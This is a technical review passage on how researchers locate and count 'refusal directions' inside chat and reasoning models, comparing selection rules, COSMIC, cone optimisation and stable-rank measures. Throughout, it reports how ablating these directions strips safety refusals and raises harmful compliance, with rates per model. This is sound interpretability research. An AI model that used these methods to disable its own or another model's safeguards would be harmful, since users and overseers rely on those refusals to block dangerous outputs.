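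This check covers only the first token of the reply, so it can miss damage that appears later. Qwen 7B's chosen direction had a divergence of 0.069, yet erasing it lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 48.1 to 41.8. Gemma 7B's direction had a higher divergence, 0.091, but the model's score fell only from 32.0 to 31.3.

The rule does not weigh its measures against each other. It selects a candidate with an ablation score of −10 and a divergence of 0.099 over one with a score of −9.9 and a divergence of 0.01, even though the second is less disruptive and would usually be better for measurement.

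The refusal score is also rough. The altered Llama-3 70B's reply about the flat Earth began "I'm happy to help!", which would count as a refusal under a score based on the token "I". The team used the score only to choose directions and filter prompts, not for the final results.

### Which layers and tokens the rule chose

The table lists the layer and token position the rule selects for each of the 13 models. Layers are numbered from 0. Token positions count back from the reply, so −1 is the last token before it.

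| Model | Layer | Depth | Token | Score on harmful prompts, ablated | Score on harmless prompts, added | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | −1 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | −1 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | −1 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | −1 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | −5 | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
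| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | −1 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | −2 | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | −1 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | −1 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | −1 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | −1 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | −5 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
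| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | −5 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The chosen depths range from 26% of the network in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B, though both models have the same number of layers. Even within the Llama-2 family, the rule selects a deeper layer in the 13B model than in the 70B model, both as a fraction of the network and by layer number.

Qwen 72B has 80 layers, so the rule's 80% limit makes layer 63 the last one allowed, and the selected layer was 62. If ablation scores kept improving beyond the limit, the choice of layer would reflect the limit as much as the model.

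Nine of the directions come from the last token, three from the fifth-from-last token and one from the second-from-last. In Llama-3, the fifth-from-last token comes right after the request, next to the position where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal. The Llama-3 directions may therefore carry more of that signal than directions taken from the end of the template, but the selection scores don't measure this.

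Llama-3 70B is a hard case for the rule. Ablating the direction worked well, giving a score of −7.8, or about a 0.04% probability that a reply starts with a refusal token. But adding the direction gave an average score of only 0.126, or about 53%. The next-lowest addition score was 1.1, or 75%, in Qwen 7B.

With only 32 validation prompts, a different sample could easily have put this average below 0, and researchers applying the rule would then have rejected the direction and chosen another, perhaps from a different layer. If the scores of individual prompts had a standard deviation of 3, for example, the average would have a standard error of about 0.5, four times the margin by which the candidate passed. The Llama-3 70B results are therefore much better evidence that refusals depend on the chosen direction than that adding the direction is enough to cause them.

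### Why the rule excludes late layers

A model turns its last activation into word scores by comparing it with one vector per token, called an unembedding vector. Ignoring normalisation, the score of token $w$ is $\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}$. After ablation at the end of the network, it becomes

$$\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

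If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ points along the unembedding vector for "I", the two terms cancel and the score of "I" is always 0. Whatever the model has computed about the request, it then can't raise this score to make "I cannot" a more likely opening. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is at right angles to that vector, ablation at this point leaves the score unchanged, and any loss of refusal must come from changes to earlier computation.

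Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the network to avoid directions that suppress particular words. In the 28-layer model Qwen3-1.7B, Itai and colleagues found that an abstention direction from layer 28 mainly promotes words that open a reply. The exclusion matters because such a direction could do very well on the 2024 refusal score, which depends entirely on the opening token.

A small check on Llama-3 8B suggests that the rule avoided this problem. With its layer 12 direction ablated, the model could still repeat a stock refusal sentence when asked to, which it couldn't have done if the ablation had simply blocked the opening "I".

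The 80% limit is a judgement call. It excludes most of the last quarter of the network, where Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write most of their refusal evidence, so finding a middle layer with this rule isn't evidence that refusal is absent from the late ones.

### Choosing by the similarity of activations

The 2024 score requires researchers to know in advance how a model begins its refusals. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a comparison of activations. Their method first finds the 10% of layers where the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least similar, then tests whether each candidate direction can make one group's activations resemble the other's at those layers.

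Write $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for the average activation on harmless prompts and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ for the average on harmful ones. Adding the candidate to harmless prompts gives $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_+$, and ablating it on harmful prompts gives $\bar{\mathbf{b}}_-$. The score is

$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_+, \bar{\mathbf{b}}) + \cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}, \bar{\mathbf{b}}_-)$$

A perfect candidate would score 2, because adding it would make harmless activations point the same way as harmful ones and ablating it would do the reverse.

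COSMIC does not require researchers to know what a refusal looks like. It still uses model outputs, because it keeps the KL condition from 2024, which compares output probabilities. Siu and colleagues' description of the method as entirely independent of model outputs is therefore not quite right. COSMIC also keeps the 80% limit.

The team ran both methods on eight chat models. They also tried COSMIC with a different intervention, *affine concept editing*, which removes the component along the refusal direction at a single layer and adds back its average value on harmless prompts. Each cell in the table gives the chosen layer and token position.

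| Model | 2024 rule | COSMIC | COSMIC with affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25, −5 | 25, −5 | 32, −1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11, −5 | 10, −5 | 14, −2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12, −5 | 11, −1 | 12, −1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50, −3 | 49, −3 | 57, −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15, −1 | 15, −1 | 19, −4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 0, −4 | 21, −2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23, −1 | 23, −2 | 24, −2 |
| Gemma-7B | 14, −1 | 14, −4 | 18, −1 |

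In the seven models where both methods found a direction, the 2024 rule and COSMIC pick layers at most one apart, but they pick different token positions in three of the models. The agreement on layers is good evidence that the layer choice doesn't depend on the first-token score.

The chosen layer depends on the intervention. With affine editing, COSMIC picks a later layer in every model, probably because affine editing acts only once, so later components can write the removed signal back after an early edit.

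A similarity score can select a direction that does almost nothing, as COSMIC's did on Gemma-2-27B. The direction came from layer 0 at a template token, where the activation is just the token's embedding. That embedding is the same for every prompt, so the difference between the harmful and harmless averages should be zero apart from rounding error. The direction probably scored well because Gemma-2-27B's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are unusually similar to begin with, so their cosine similarity stays high even when the vector changes nothing.

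Late-layer directions from the last token cause a different error. In Llama-3.1-70B with affine editing, the similarity score peaked between layers 25 and 35 for the other four tokens but surged after layer 35 for the last token. Siu and colleagues attribute the surge to the last token's closeness to the reply, since changing it can alter the next token's activations in late layers without affecting the earlier processing behind refusal. They treat these candidates as false positives and discard any last-token direction from a layer beyond the other tokens' typical peak.

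COSMIC's most effective directions often come from layers where the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are nearly parallel. Choosing the extraction layer by the largest angle between these averages would therefore have missed them. COSMIC uses the angle only to choose the layers at which it measures a candidate direction's effects.

Siu and colleagues also tested selection on models whose system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) told them to refuse everything. The 2024 score can't rank candidates properly here because harmless prompts produce refusals too. When the system prompt was added only to the validation prompts, COSMIC chose the same layer and token as before in 10 of 12 cases.

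In Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two exceptions, the choice moved from layer 49 to layer 58, but the effects hardly changed. Ablating the original direction led to unsafe replies on 88% of harmful prompts, and ablating the new one did so on 89%. Adding the original and new directions caused refusals on 69% and 63% of harmless prompts, respectively. At least in this model, the best layer is one of several that work about equally well.

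For Llama-3.1-70B, COSMIC chose layer 25 and token position −5 both with and without the system prompt. It computed the direction from the same prompts each time, so the vector should have been identical. Yet adding it caused refusals on about 70% of harmless prompts in one experiment and 46% in the other. The cause is unclear, but this gap, like the borderline score in Llama-3 70B, is a reason to be cautious about addition results in very large Llama models.

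### Choosing by correlation with refusal

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) chose layers by how well they predict refusal. It studied refusals on politically sensitive topics, mainly in Qwen3-Next-80B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. These refusals are often evasive or one-sided answers, which a search for stock phrases would miss.

In one study, researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and had a second model judge whether each was a refusal. They combined the judgements into a score from −1 (the model complies) to 1 (it refuses), giving more weight to answers the model was more likely to produce. At each layer, they projected the last activation before generation onto that layer's refusal direction and measured how well the projections correlated with the scores. They ranked layers by this correlation minus a penalty for errors, especially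 projections with the wrong sign.

The correlation was highest, at 0.835, at layer 42 of 48, about 88% of the way through the model. The 2024 rule would have excluded this layer, but García-Ferrero and colleagues could select it because they discard only the deepest 5% of layers.

The late peak in correlation doesn't establish that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers, although the paper takes it as confirmation. Late activations are closer to the output and so should predict it better, even if earlier layers determine whether the model refuses. The prompts also confound refusal with topic. Most of those meant to produce refusals are about sensitive political topics, while many of the others are mathematics, coding or everyday conversation. A direction that represented political topics would correlate strongly with refusal in this data even if it played no part in causing it.

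Steering experiments provide some causal evidence. The best configuration cut political refusals from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests on a separate benchmark. But this configuration changed 16 layers at once, so the result provides little evidence about whether layer 42 is a better place to intervene than layer 20.

### Choosing a fixed fraction of depth

The simplest approach is to pick a depth in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts refusal directions at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the network's depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 12, 20 and 24.

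Choosing the layer at a fixed fraction of a model's depth keeps researchers from adjusting the choice, even unintentionally, to get the result they want. It also makes models of different sizes easy to compare. Chua and colleagues found that separation scores line up by relative depth in two Llama models, which gives some support for using a fixed fraction within a model family.

However, the 2024 choices suggest that the 36% depth transfers poorly between models. In an 80-layer model, it corresponds to layer 29, which is close to the chosen layers in Llama-2 70B (21) and Llama-3 70B (25) but 33 layers before the one in Qwen 72B. No single fraction fits the Llama-2 family either, where the rule's choices range from 26% to 65% of depth.

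At the 36% setting, the persona study's formula gives layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 10 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, but the study adds the refusal direction at layer 14 in both. It describes layer 14 as one where adding the direction had passed a check for making the model refuse benign requests, so the researchers seem to have chosen the layer by this test rather than by the fixed fraction.

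Even a layer that works well for addition in an ordinary model can fail once something later in the network has changed. When the study steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona at layer 20, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised them to only 3%, whereas adding it at layer 22 raised them to 43%.

### Choosing tokens in a reasoning trace

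A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between the template and its answer, and its decision can change along the way.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* measured how much refusal depends on the reasoning trace in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they shared a trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

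Two traces for the same prompt have identical activations at the template tokens, so nothing measured at those tokens, including a refusal direction, can explain why one trace ends in refusal and the other in compliance.

The study also took prompts on which different traces had led to different outcomes, cut the traces off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. The model's average compliance over 15 attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 when it began by saying that it was trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, but 0.00 when it began by saying that someone was asking how to do this. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

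The best token position depends on the model. The study found refusal directions by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. This isolates refusal more closely than the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts.

The study tried averaging activations over the template tokens and over the whole trace. Averaging over the whole trace avoids picking one token, but it combines activations from before and after the decision. If the first sentence settles the outcome, nearly all of the average comes from afterwards. The resulting direction might mainly reflect what the model writes after a refusal is settled, such as a discussion of its policies. If the decision forms gradually, the average blends several stages that may have different directions.

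Ablating these directions increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original values. The study concludes that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models. A poor choice of tokens could also explain these results. Measuring at the end of the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would help distinguish the two explanations.

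### How arbitrary the choice is

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues applied the 2024 approach to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and the official chat model. They chose layer 11 in all three, but token −4 in the base model, −2 in the fine-tuned version and −1 in the chat model. In each of two other model families, the base and chat models used the same layer and token.

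The token positions aren't directly comparable, because the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B used different templates. The base model's template just labels the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", so its fourth token from the end may fall on the request itself, where harmfulness is usually the stronger signal. That would make sense for the base model, which refused only 21% of harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues also tested the official chat model with the 2024 rule, which allows a better comparison. They got layer 11 too, but token −5 instead of −1, at the opposite end of the template. They drew harmful prompts from four datasets, while Du and colleagues used one, which may be enough to explain the difference.

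Three other models, Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma-2-9B, also appear in two studies that used the rule, and both the layer and the token match. Across all four models, the rule selects the same layer every time and the same token in three. Its choice of layer is more reproducible than one might expect, given that it selects from hundreds of candidates using a few dozen prompts.

A different selection standard can just as consistently lead to a different layer, so reproducibly choosing layer 11 doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B refuses there. The forum study, which used only the final token and scored full replies, got its highest compliance from layer 9.

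The choice of token can also affect a study's conclusions. Du and colleagues report a very low cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and conclude that post-training changes the direction. But they took the two directions from different tokens in different templates, which could account for some of the difference.

In Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested, the base and chat directions come from the same layer and token, and the templates are nearly the same. Ablating the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by ablating the chat model's own direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the tokens didn't match, ablating the base direction cut refusals only from 98% to 95%. Mismatched tokens can't be the only reason for poor transfer, because ablating the base direction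 in Gemma-2-9B, where the layer and token matched, cut refusals only from 98% to 87%. Still, the claim that training changes the direction would be stronger if the Llama comparison had used matching tokens.

### What a paper needs to report

A layer number is ambiguous unless the paper states its numbering convention. Siu and colleagues point out that the output of layer 14 is the input of layer 15, so two papers can give different numbers for the same activation. An error of one layer could matter in Llama-3.1-8B, given the gap between layers 9 and 10. Token positions are even easier to confuse, so a paper should print the full template and mark the chosen token, as Arditi and colleagues do with their post-instruction tokens.

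Reproducing a refusal direction requires knowing the prompts used to compute it, as well as the layer and token position. In Siu and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-72B, COSMIC selected layer 58 and token −5 whether or not the training prompts included a system prompt that forced refusals. Ablating the direction computed without that system prompt led to unsafe replies on 89% of harmful prompts, compared with 17% for the direction computed with it.

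Papers should also report the candidates, the ranking method and any limits on the selection. With this information, a reader can see that Qwen 72B's layer is almost at the edge of the permitted range and that Llama-3 70B barely passed the addition test. If the intervention layer differs from the extraction layer, as it may in the persona study, the paper should give both.

The most useful information to report would be the score of every candidate, which Arditi and colleagues plot for Llama-3 8B. The best score alone can't show whether the chosen layer is far better than its neighbours or one of many that work equally well. Repeating the selection with different samples of prompts would show how often the same layer is selected. Running the paper's main experiment with the second-best candidate would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

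## Counting the dimensions of refusal at a single layer

A difference-in-means gives one direction per layer and token, even if describing refusal there takes more than one. Studies that look for more have found between one and five dimensions, and their counts sometimes differ even between closely related models. They disagree partly because they count different things.

### Four counts

Two of the counts describe how activations spread out, and researchers can compute them without intervening on the model. Both can start from a matrix $M$ with one row per harmful prompt. Each row is the prompt's activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts, so the average row is the difference-in-means $\mathbf{r}$. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the rows extend in different directions. The square of the first, $\sigma_1^2$, is the sum of the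 rows' squared lengths along the direction where that sum is largest. The next, $\sigma_2^2$, is the largest such sum along any direction at right angles to the first, and each later square adds the requirement of being at right angles to all the earlier directions.

The *variance count* is the number of directions it takes to explain most of the variation among the rows. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from every row and then finds the singular values of what remains. The count is the smallest $k$ for which

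$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 80%.

The *stable rank* compares the total squared length of the rows with the part along the single best direction:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank doesn't require a threshold or have to be a whole number. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) explain in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and reflects how fast the singular values fall. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however many dimensions the rows span.

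The other two counts depend on what the model does when researchers change its activations. *Steering dimensionality* is the smallest number of directions needed to induce and suppress a behaviour reliably. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether researchers have found that number. Each added direction should strengthen control, or at least not weaken it, until they reach the number, and further directions should make little difference.

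The last count is the dimension of a *concept cone*, a term from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. A cone with $N$ perpendicular basis vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ contains all their non-negative mixtures except zero:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

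A refusal cone consists of all the weighted mixtures of $N$ basis directions, and every direction in it must control refusal by itself. The weights can't be negative because reversing a direction reverses its effect. The cone dimension of a layer is the largest $N$ for which such a cone exists.

### Four answers from the same data

Suppose a layer's activations have three coordinates and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 8. All harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0), and four harmful prompts are at (10, 2, 0), (10, −2, 0), (10, 0, 2) and (10, 0, −2).

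The variance count is 2. Subtracting the average row, (10, 0, 0), removes the refusal direction and leaves variation only along the second and third axes, which have nothing to do with refusal. The variation is equal along these two axes, so both are needed to reach 80%.

The squared coordinates sum to 400, 8 and 8 along the three axes. Dividing their total, 416, by the largest sum, 400, gives a stable rank of 1.04.

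The steering dimensionality is 1. Ablating the first axis, which sets the first coordinate to zero, stops all four refusals, and adding (10, 0, 0) to a harmless prompt's activation causes a refusal.

The cone dimension is 3. The cone's three basis directions can be pictured as the edges that meet at one corner of a cube, with the first axis running from that corner to the opposite one. The edges are perpendicular to one another, and each makes an angle of about 55 degrees with the axis. Ablating an edge direction reduces the first coordinate of the average harmful activation by a third, from 10 to 6.7. For individual harmful prompts, the coordinate falls to 7.6 or less, which is below the refusal threshold of 8. Adding a vector of length 15 along an edge raises a harmless prompt's first coordinate to 8.7, so the model refuses. Every non-negative mixture of the edges makes a smaller angle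 with the axis than the edges do, so ablating or adding it has the same effect.

### Steering dimensionality in two models

Wang and colleagues measured steering dimensionality in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, both for safety refusals and for what they call refusal in general contexts. For safety refusals, they took the differences between activations on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusal, they took the activations at the last token of answers to harmless questions, using 200 pairs in which one answer refused and the other complied.

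They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set of differences, using three methods. K-means sorts the differences into clusters and takes each cluster's average as a direction, so with one cluster it gives the mean difference. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences extend furthest. PCA does the same after subtracting the average difference. The score was the share of replies that were both coherent and showed the intended change.

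One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, ablating it stopped them from refusing harmful ones, and using more directions helped little. All three methods produced an effective direction in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD did in Llama.

PCA's failure in Llama fits the three-coordinate example. If the refusal signal is nearly the same size for every pair, subtracting the average removes it, and the leading component describes something else, such as topic. PCA's success in Qwen suggests that the signal's strength varies between pairs in that model, so some of it remains after the subtraction.

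Wang and colleagues conclude that several distinct directions can control safety refusal equally well. The agreement between K-means and SVD is weak support for this, because the two methods give almost the same vector when one shared difference dominates the data, and exactly the same vector in the example. The Qwen result is better support, because PCA discards the shared difference that the other two methods mostly pick up.

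For general refusal, even five directions weren't enough. In Llama, the effect of adding K-means directions levelled off after three, but ablation did almost nothing in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusal didn't help much either when the model was instructed to refuse every request.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a much richer geometry. It could also mean that the last token of an answer is a poor place to measure. By then the model has already written its refusal, so the differences may describe the finished text better than the decision to refuse. Adding a sixth or a twentieth direction from the same token wouldn't fix that. The experiment shows that these particular subspaces fail, but the number of directions that would succeed remains unknown.

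An experiment by Joad and colleagues also suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than the number of directions. Ablating their safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place, but ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppressed refusal broadly.

The count of one comes from ablating several layers, so it isn't strictly a count for a single layer. Wang and colleagues add directions only at the layer that worked best on validation prompts, but they ablate across the middle third of the network, which is about eleven layers in Llama-3.1-8B. In their formulas, each layer also has its own subspace, so a "one-dimensional" ablation can remove a different direction at each of those layers.

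### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger and colleagues search directly for vectors that control refusal instead of comparing average activations. They start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until adding more of it steadily raises the probability of refusal, and ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

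They did this for seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they used the layer that had supplied the difference-in-means direction. Ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and usually had fewer side effects. Llama-3 8B scored 52.8 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 48.7 with the difference-in-means direction ablated and 51.0 with the optimised one ablated. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include some content that isn't necessary for refusal.

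The team then optimised sets of perpendicular basis vectors, testing both the vectors and mixtures of them. To check each resulting cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

Whether a cone counts as five-dimensional depends on how weak a direction may be and still count, because the weakest sampled directions had less and less effect as the dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest samples had much less effect at five dimensions, and by another measure there was no benefit from going beyond four. The search may also have missed some directions, since Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all towards the same target replies. They say that other regions of activation space may also control refusal.

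In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models supported larger cones. The paper suggests that this is because a wider residual stream has room for more perpendicular directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But even 1,536 dimensions are far more than five perpendicular directions require, so the limit more likely depends on how much of the refusal signal each direction can remove.

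### Why both results can be right

A single direction can control refusal even in a model that has a five-dimensional refusal cone. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions needed to control refusal. Every direction in a refusal cone has to control refusal by itself, so a model with a refusal cone of any size has a steering dimensionality of 1. Cone dimension measures how large a set of directions can be when each of them controls refusal alone.

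The existence of a cone doesn't even show that the model uses more than one direction. In the three-coordinate example, the model looks only at the first coordinate, and there is still a three-dimensional cone. The same construction works for any number of dimensions, as long as the layer is wide enough. If $N$ perpendicular vectors make equal angles $\theta$ with the one axis that matters, then

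$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1}{N}$$

and ablating any one of them from an activation on that axis removes $1/N$ of it. For $N = 5$, the cosine is 0.45 and each ablation removes 20% of the signal. A model that refuses along one axis could therefore have a five-dimensional cone, provided that losing a fifth of the signal is enough to stop it from refusing.

This account predicts that the middle of a cone should work best and the basis vectors worst. That fits with Wollschläger and colleagues giving the basis vectors their own term in the optimisation because these vectors tend to degrade first. The account also predicts that inducing refusal should be easier than suppressing it. Adding a vector at 63 degrees to the axis can push an activation over any threshold if the vector is long enough, but ablating it can't remove more than about a fifth of a signal on the axis. This matches the results for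 the Qwen models, where some cones had many directions that no longer suppressed refusal when ablated, but most directions in those cones still induced it when added.

One experiment seems to be evidence against a single refusal axis. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional refusal cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With only a few samples, this suppressed more refusals than ablating one direction and sampling the same number of replies. They infer that different directions capture complementary aspects of refusal.

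A single axis could produce the same pattern, though. If the threshold in the example were 7 instead of 8, ablating one edge direction would leave the prompt at (10, −2, 0) with a first coordinate of 7.6, and the model would still refuse. Ablating either of the other edges would bring it down to 6.2. Different directions would then work for different prompts, because prompts also vary in ways that have nothing to do with refusal. (A stricter test of separate mechanisms is representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the expression of the other unchanged.)

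Traits other than refusal can also have large sets of interchangeable vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models (2026)* tested steering vectors for five traits at middle layers of two models and found that many geometrically distinct vectors had the same effect on the output. Even adding a perpendicular component to a working vector could leave its effect unchanged. The paper concludes that a vector's effect on behaviour can't show that it represents a particular concept.

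*Faithfulness to Refusal (2026)* compared two methods of choosing which 1% of a model's neurons to edit to install refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet both worked. The paper links this redundancy to the several refusal directions in activation space. But neurons in different places can write to the residual stream along the same direction, so many different sets of neurons could be sufficient even if refusal occupied a single dimension.

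### Models in which one direction falls short

Optimising a cone takes hours on a laptop. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes an estimator that takes seconds. It trains a flexible classifier on activations from harmful and harmless prompts and finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

In Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, ablating the difference-in-means direction led to harmful answers on only 7% of harmful prompts. Ablating directions found with the new estimator raised the share to 20% with one direction, 62% with three and 73% with five. Ablating random directions had no effect on this model. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, ablating one difference-in-means direction was enough to reach 80%.

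Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Arditi and colleagues suppressed most refusals with one direction in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Unlike Winninger's, those models didn't write out their reasoning before answering. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt, before the reasoning starts, so some of the missing effect may come from later steps that determine whether the model refuses.

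The extra directions also fail to meet half of the definition of steering dimensionality. Adding the first direction to Qwen3-8B's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some of them, but it soon produced gibberish, and adding any of the other three had little or no effect. So in this model, one direction is enough to induce refusal, but several are necessary to suppress it.

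### Variance counts by depth

Maskey and colleagues counted the principal components that explain 80% of the variance at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, separately for harmful refusals and for mistaken refusals of harmless tasks. The mistaken refusals consistently required more components, and the gap persisted through the middle layers. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because there were fewer mistaken refusals, which if anything limits how many components they could require.

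The result shows that wrongly refused prompts vary in more ways than rightly refused ones, but this doesn't imply that controlling mistaken refusals takes more directions. PCA removes whatever the prompts in a group have in common, including any direction that makes the model refuse all of them. The remaining variation may largely reflect the tasks and texts in the prompts.

Maskey and colleagues also made a second measurement that addresses the question more directly. They computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set the best single direction captured. The figures in brackets are the set's stable rank, which is 1 divided by this share if "captured" refers to squared length.

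| Model | Mistaken refusals | Harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% (2.1) | 79.7% (1.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% (1.3) | 78.9% (1.3) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% (1.5) | 73.5% (1.4) |

Only Llama shows a large difference between over-refusals and refusals of harmful requests. In the other models, one direction summarises both nearly equally well, so the higher dimension of over-refusal may be mostly specific to Llama.

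Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, also used a variance threshold, but applied it to how safety training changes the model's activations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further to refuse jailbreak prompts, fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones at each layer, and counted the directions that account for most of the change.

After supervised fine-tuning, the count was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 of 32, and fell back to 1 at the last layer. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the count was still rising at the last layer. Pan and colleagues suspect that the paired data led to more varied outputs.

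The early count of 1 needs careful interpretation because the measure ignores the size of the change, so a tiny shift along one direction gives the same count as a large one. The paper takes the early count as a sign that training added no new directions there.

Some of the additional directions in the middle layers may represent features of the request that influence refusal, rather than separately controlling refusal. At layer 14, the largest component was strongly connected to the main refusal-related component at layer 25. The second largest responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and had a weak negative connection to the layer 25 component. A direction that represents a feature of the request would add to the variance count but not to the steering dimensionality.

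### Stable rank and the wording of refusals

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured stable rank in the 16-layer model OLMo-2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts from each of seven datasets. The stable rank was between about 1 and 3, out of a possible 60, at both layer 7 and layer 15, the last layer.

Labunets didn't subtract the average row, and this largely determines what the number means. If the shared difference $\mathbf{r}$ is the longest direction in the data and the prompts scatter at right angles to it, then

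$$\text{sr}(M) \approx 1 + \frac{s^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared distance of a prompt from the group's average. A stable rank of 2 means that this scatter is as large as the shared difference, in squared length. Any group of prompts that sits far from the harmless average will have a stable rank near 1, whatever sets it apart. A low value is therefore no sign that the shared difference controls refusal.

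Comparing layers by stable rank is also risky. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can change its stable rank drastically, even though no information is lost. If a layer divided the first coordinate in the example by five, the harmful prompts would move to (2, ±2, 0) and (2, 0, ±2), and the stable rank would rise from 1.04 to 2. The model would still refuse exactly the same prompts if its threshold were also divided by five, from 8 to 1.6.

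Labunets connects the low stable rank to the way developers train refusals. When a model learns to begin a reply with a certain token, training pushes its last activation towards the vector for that token. If all the example refusals begin with "I", they all push in much the same direction. Representing each example's first token as a row with a single 1 in that token's column gives a matrix $E$ whose stable rank is

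$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. The value is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if they start in sixteen equally common ways. If half of them start with "I", it is 2, however varied the others are.

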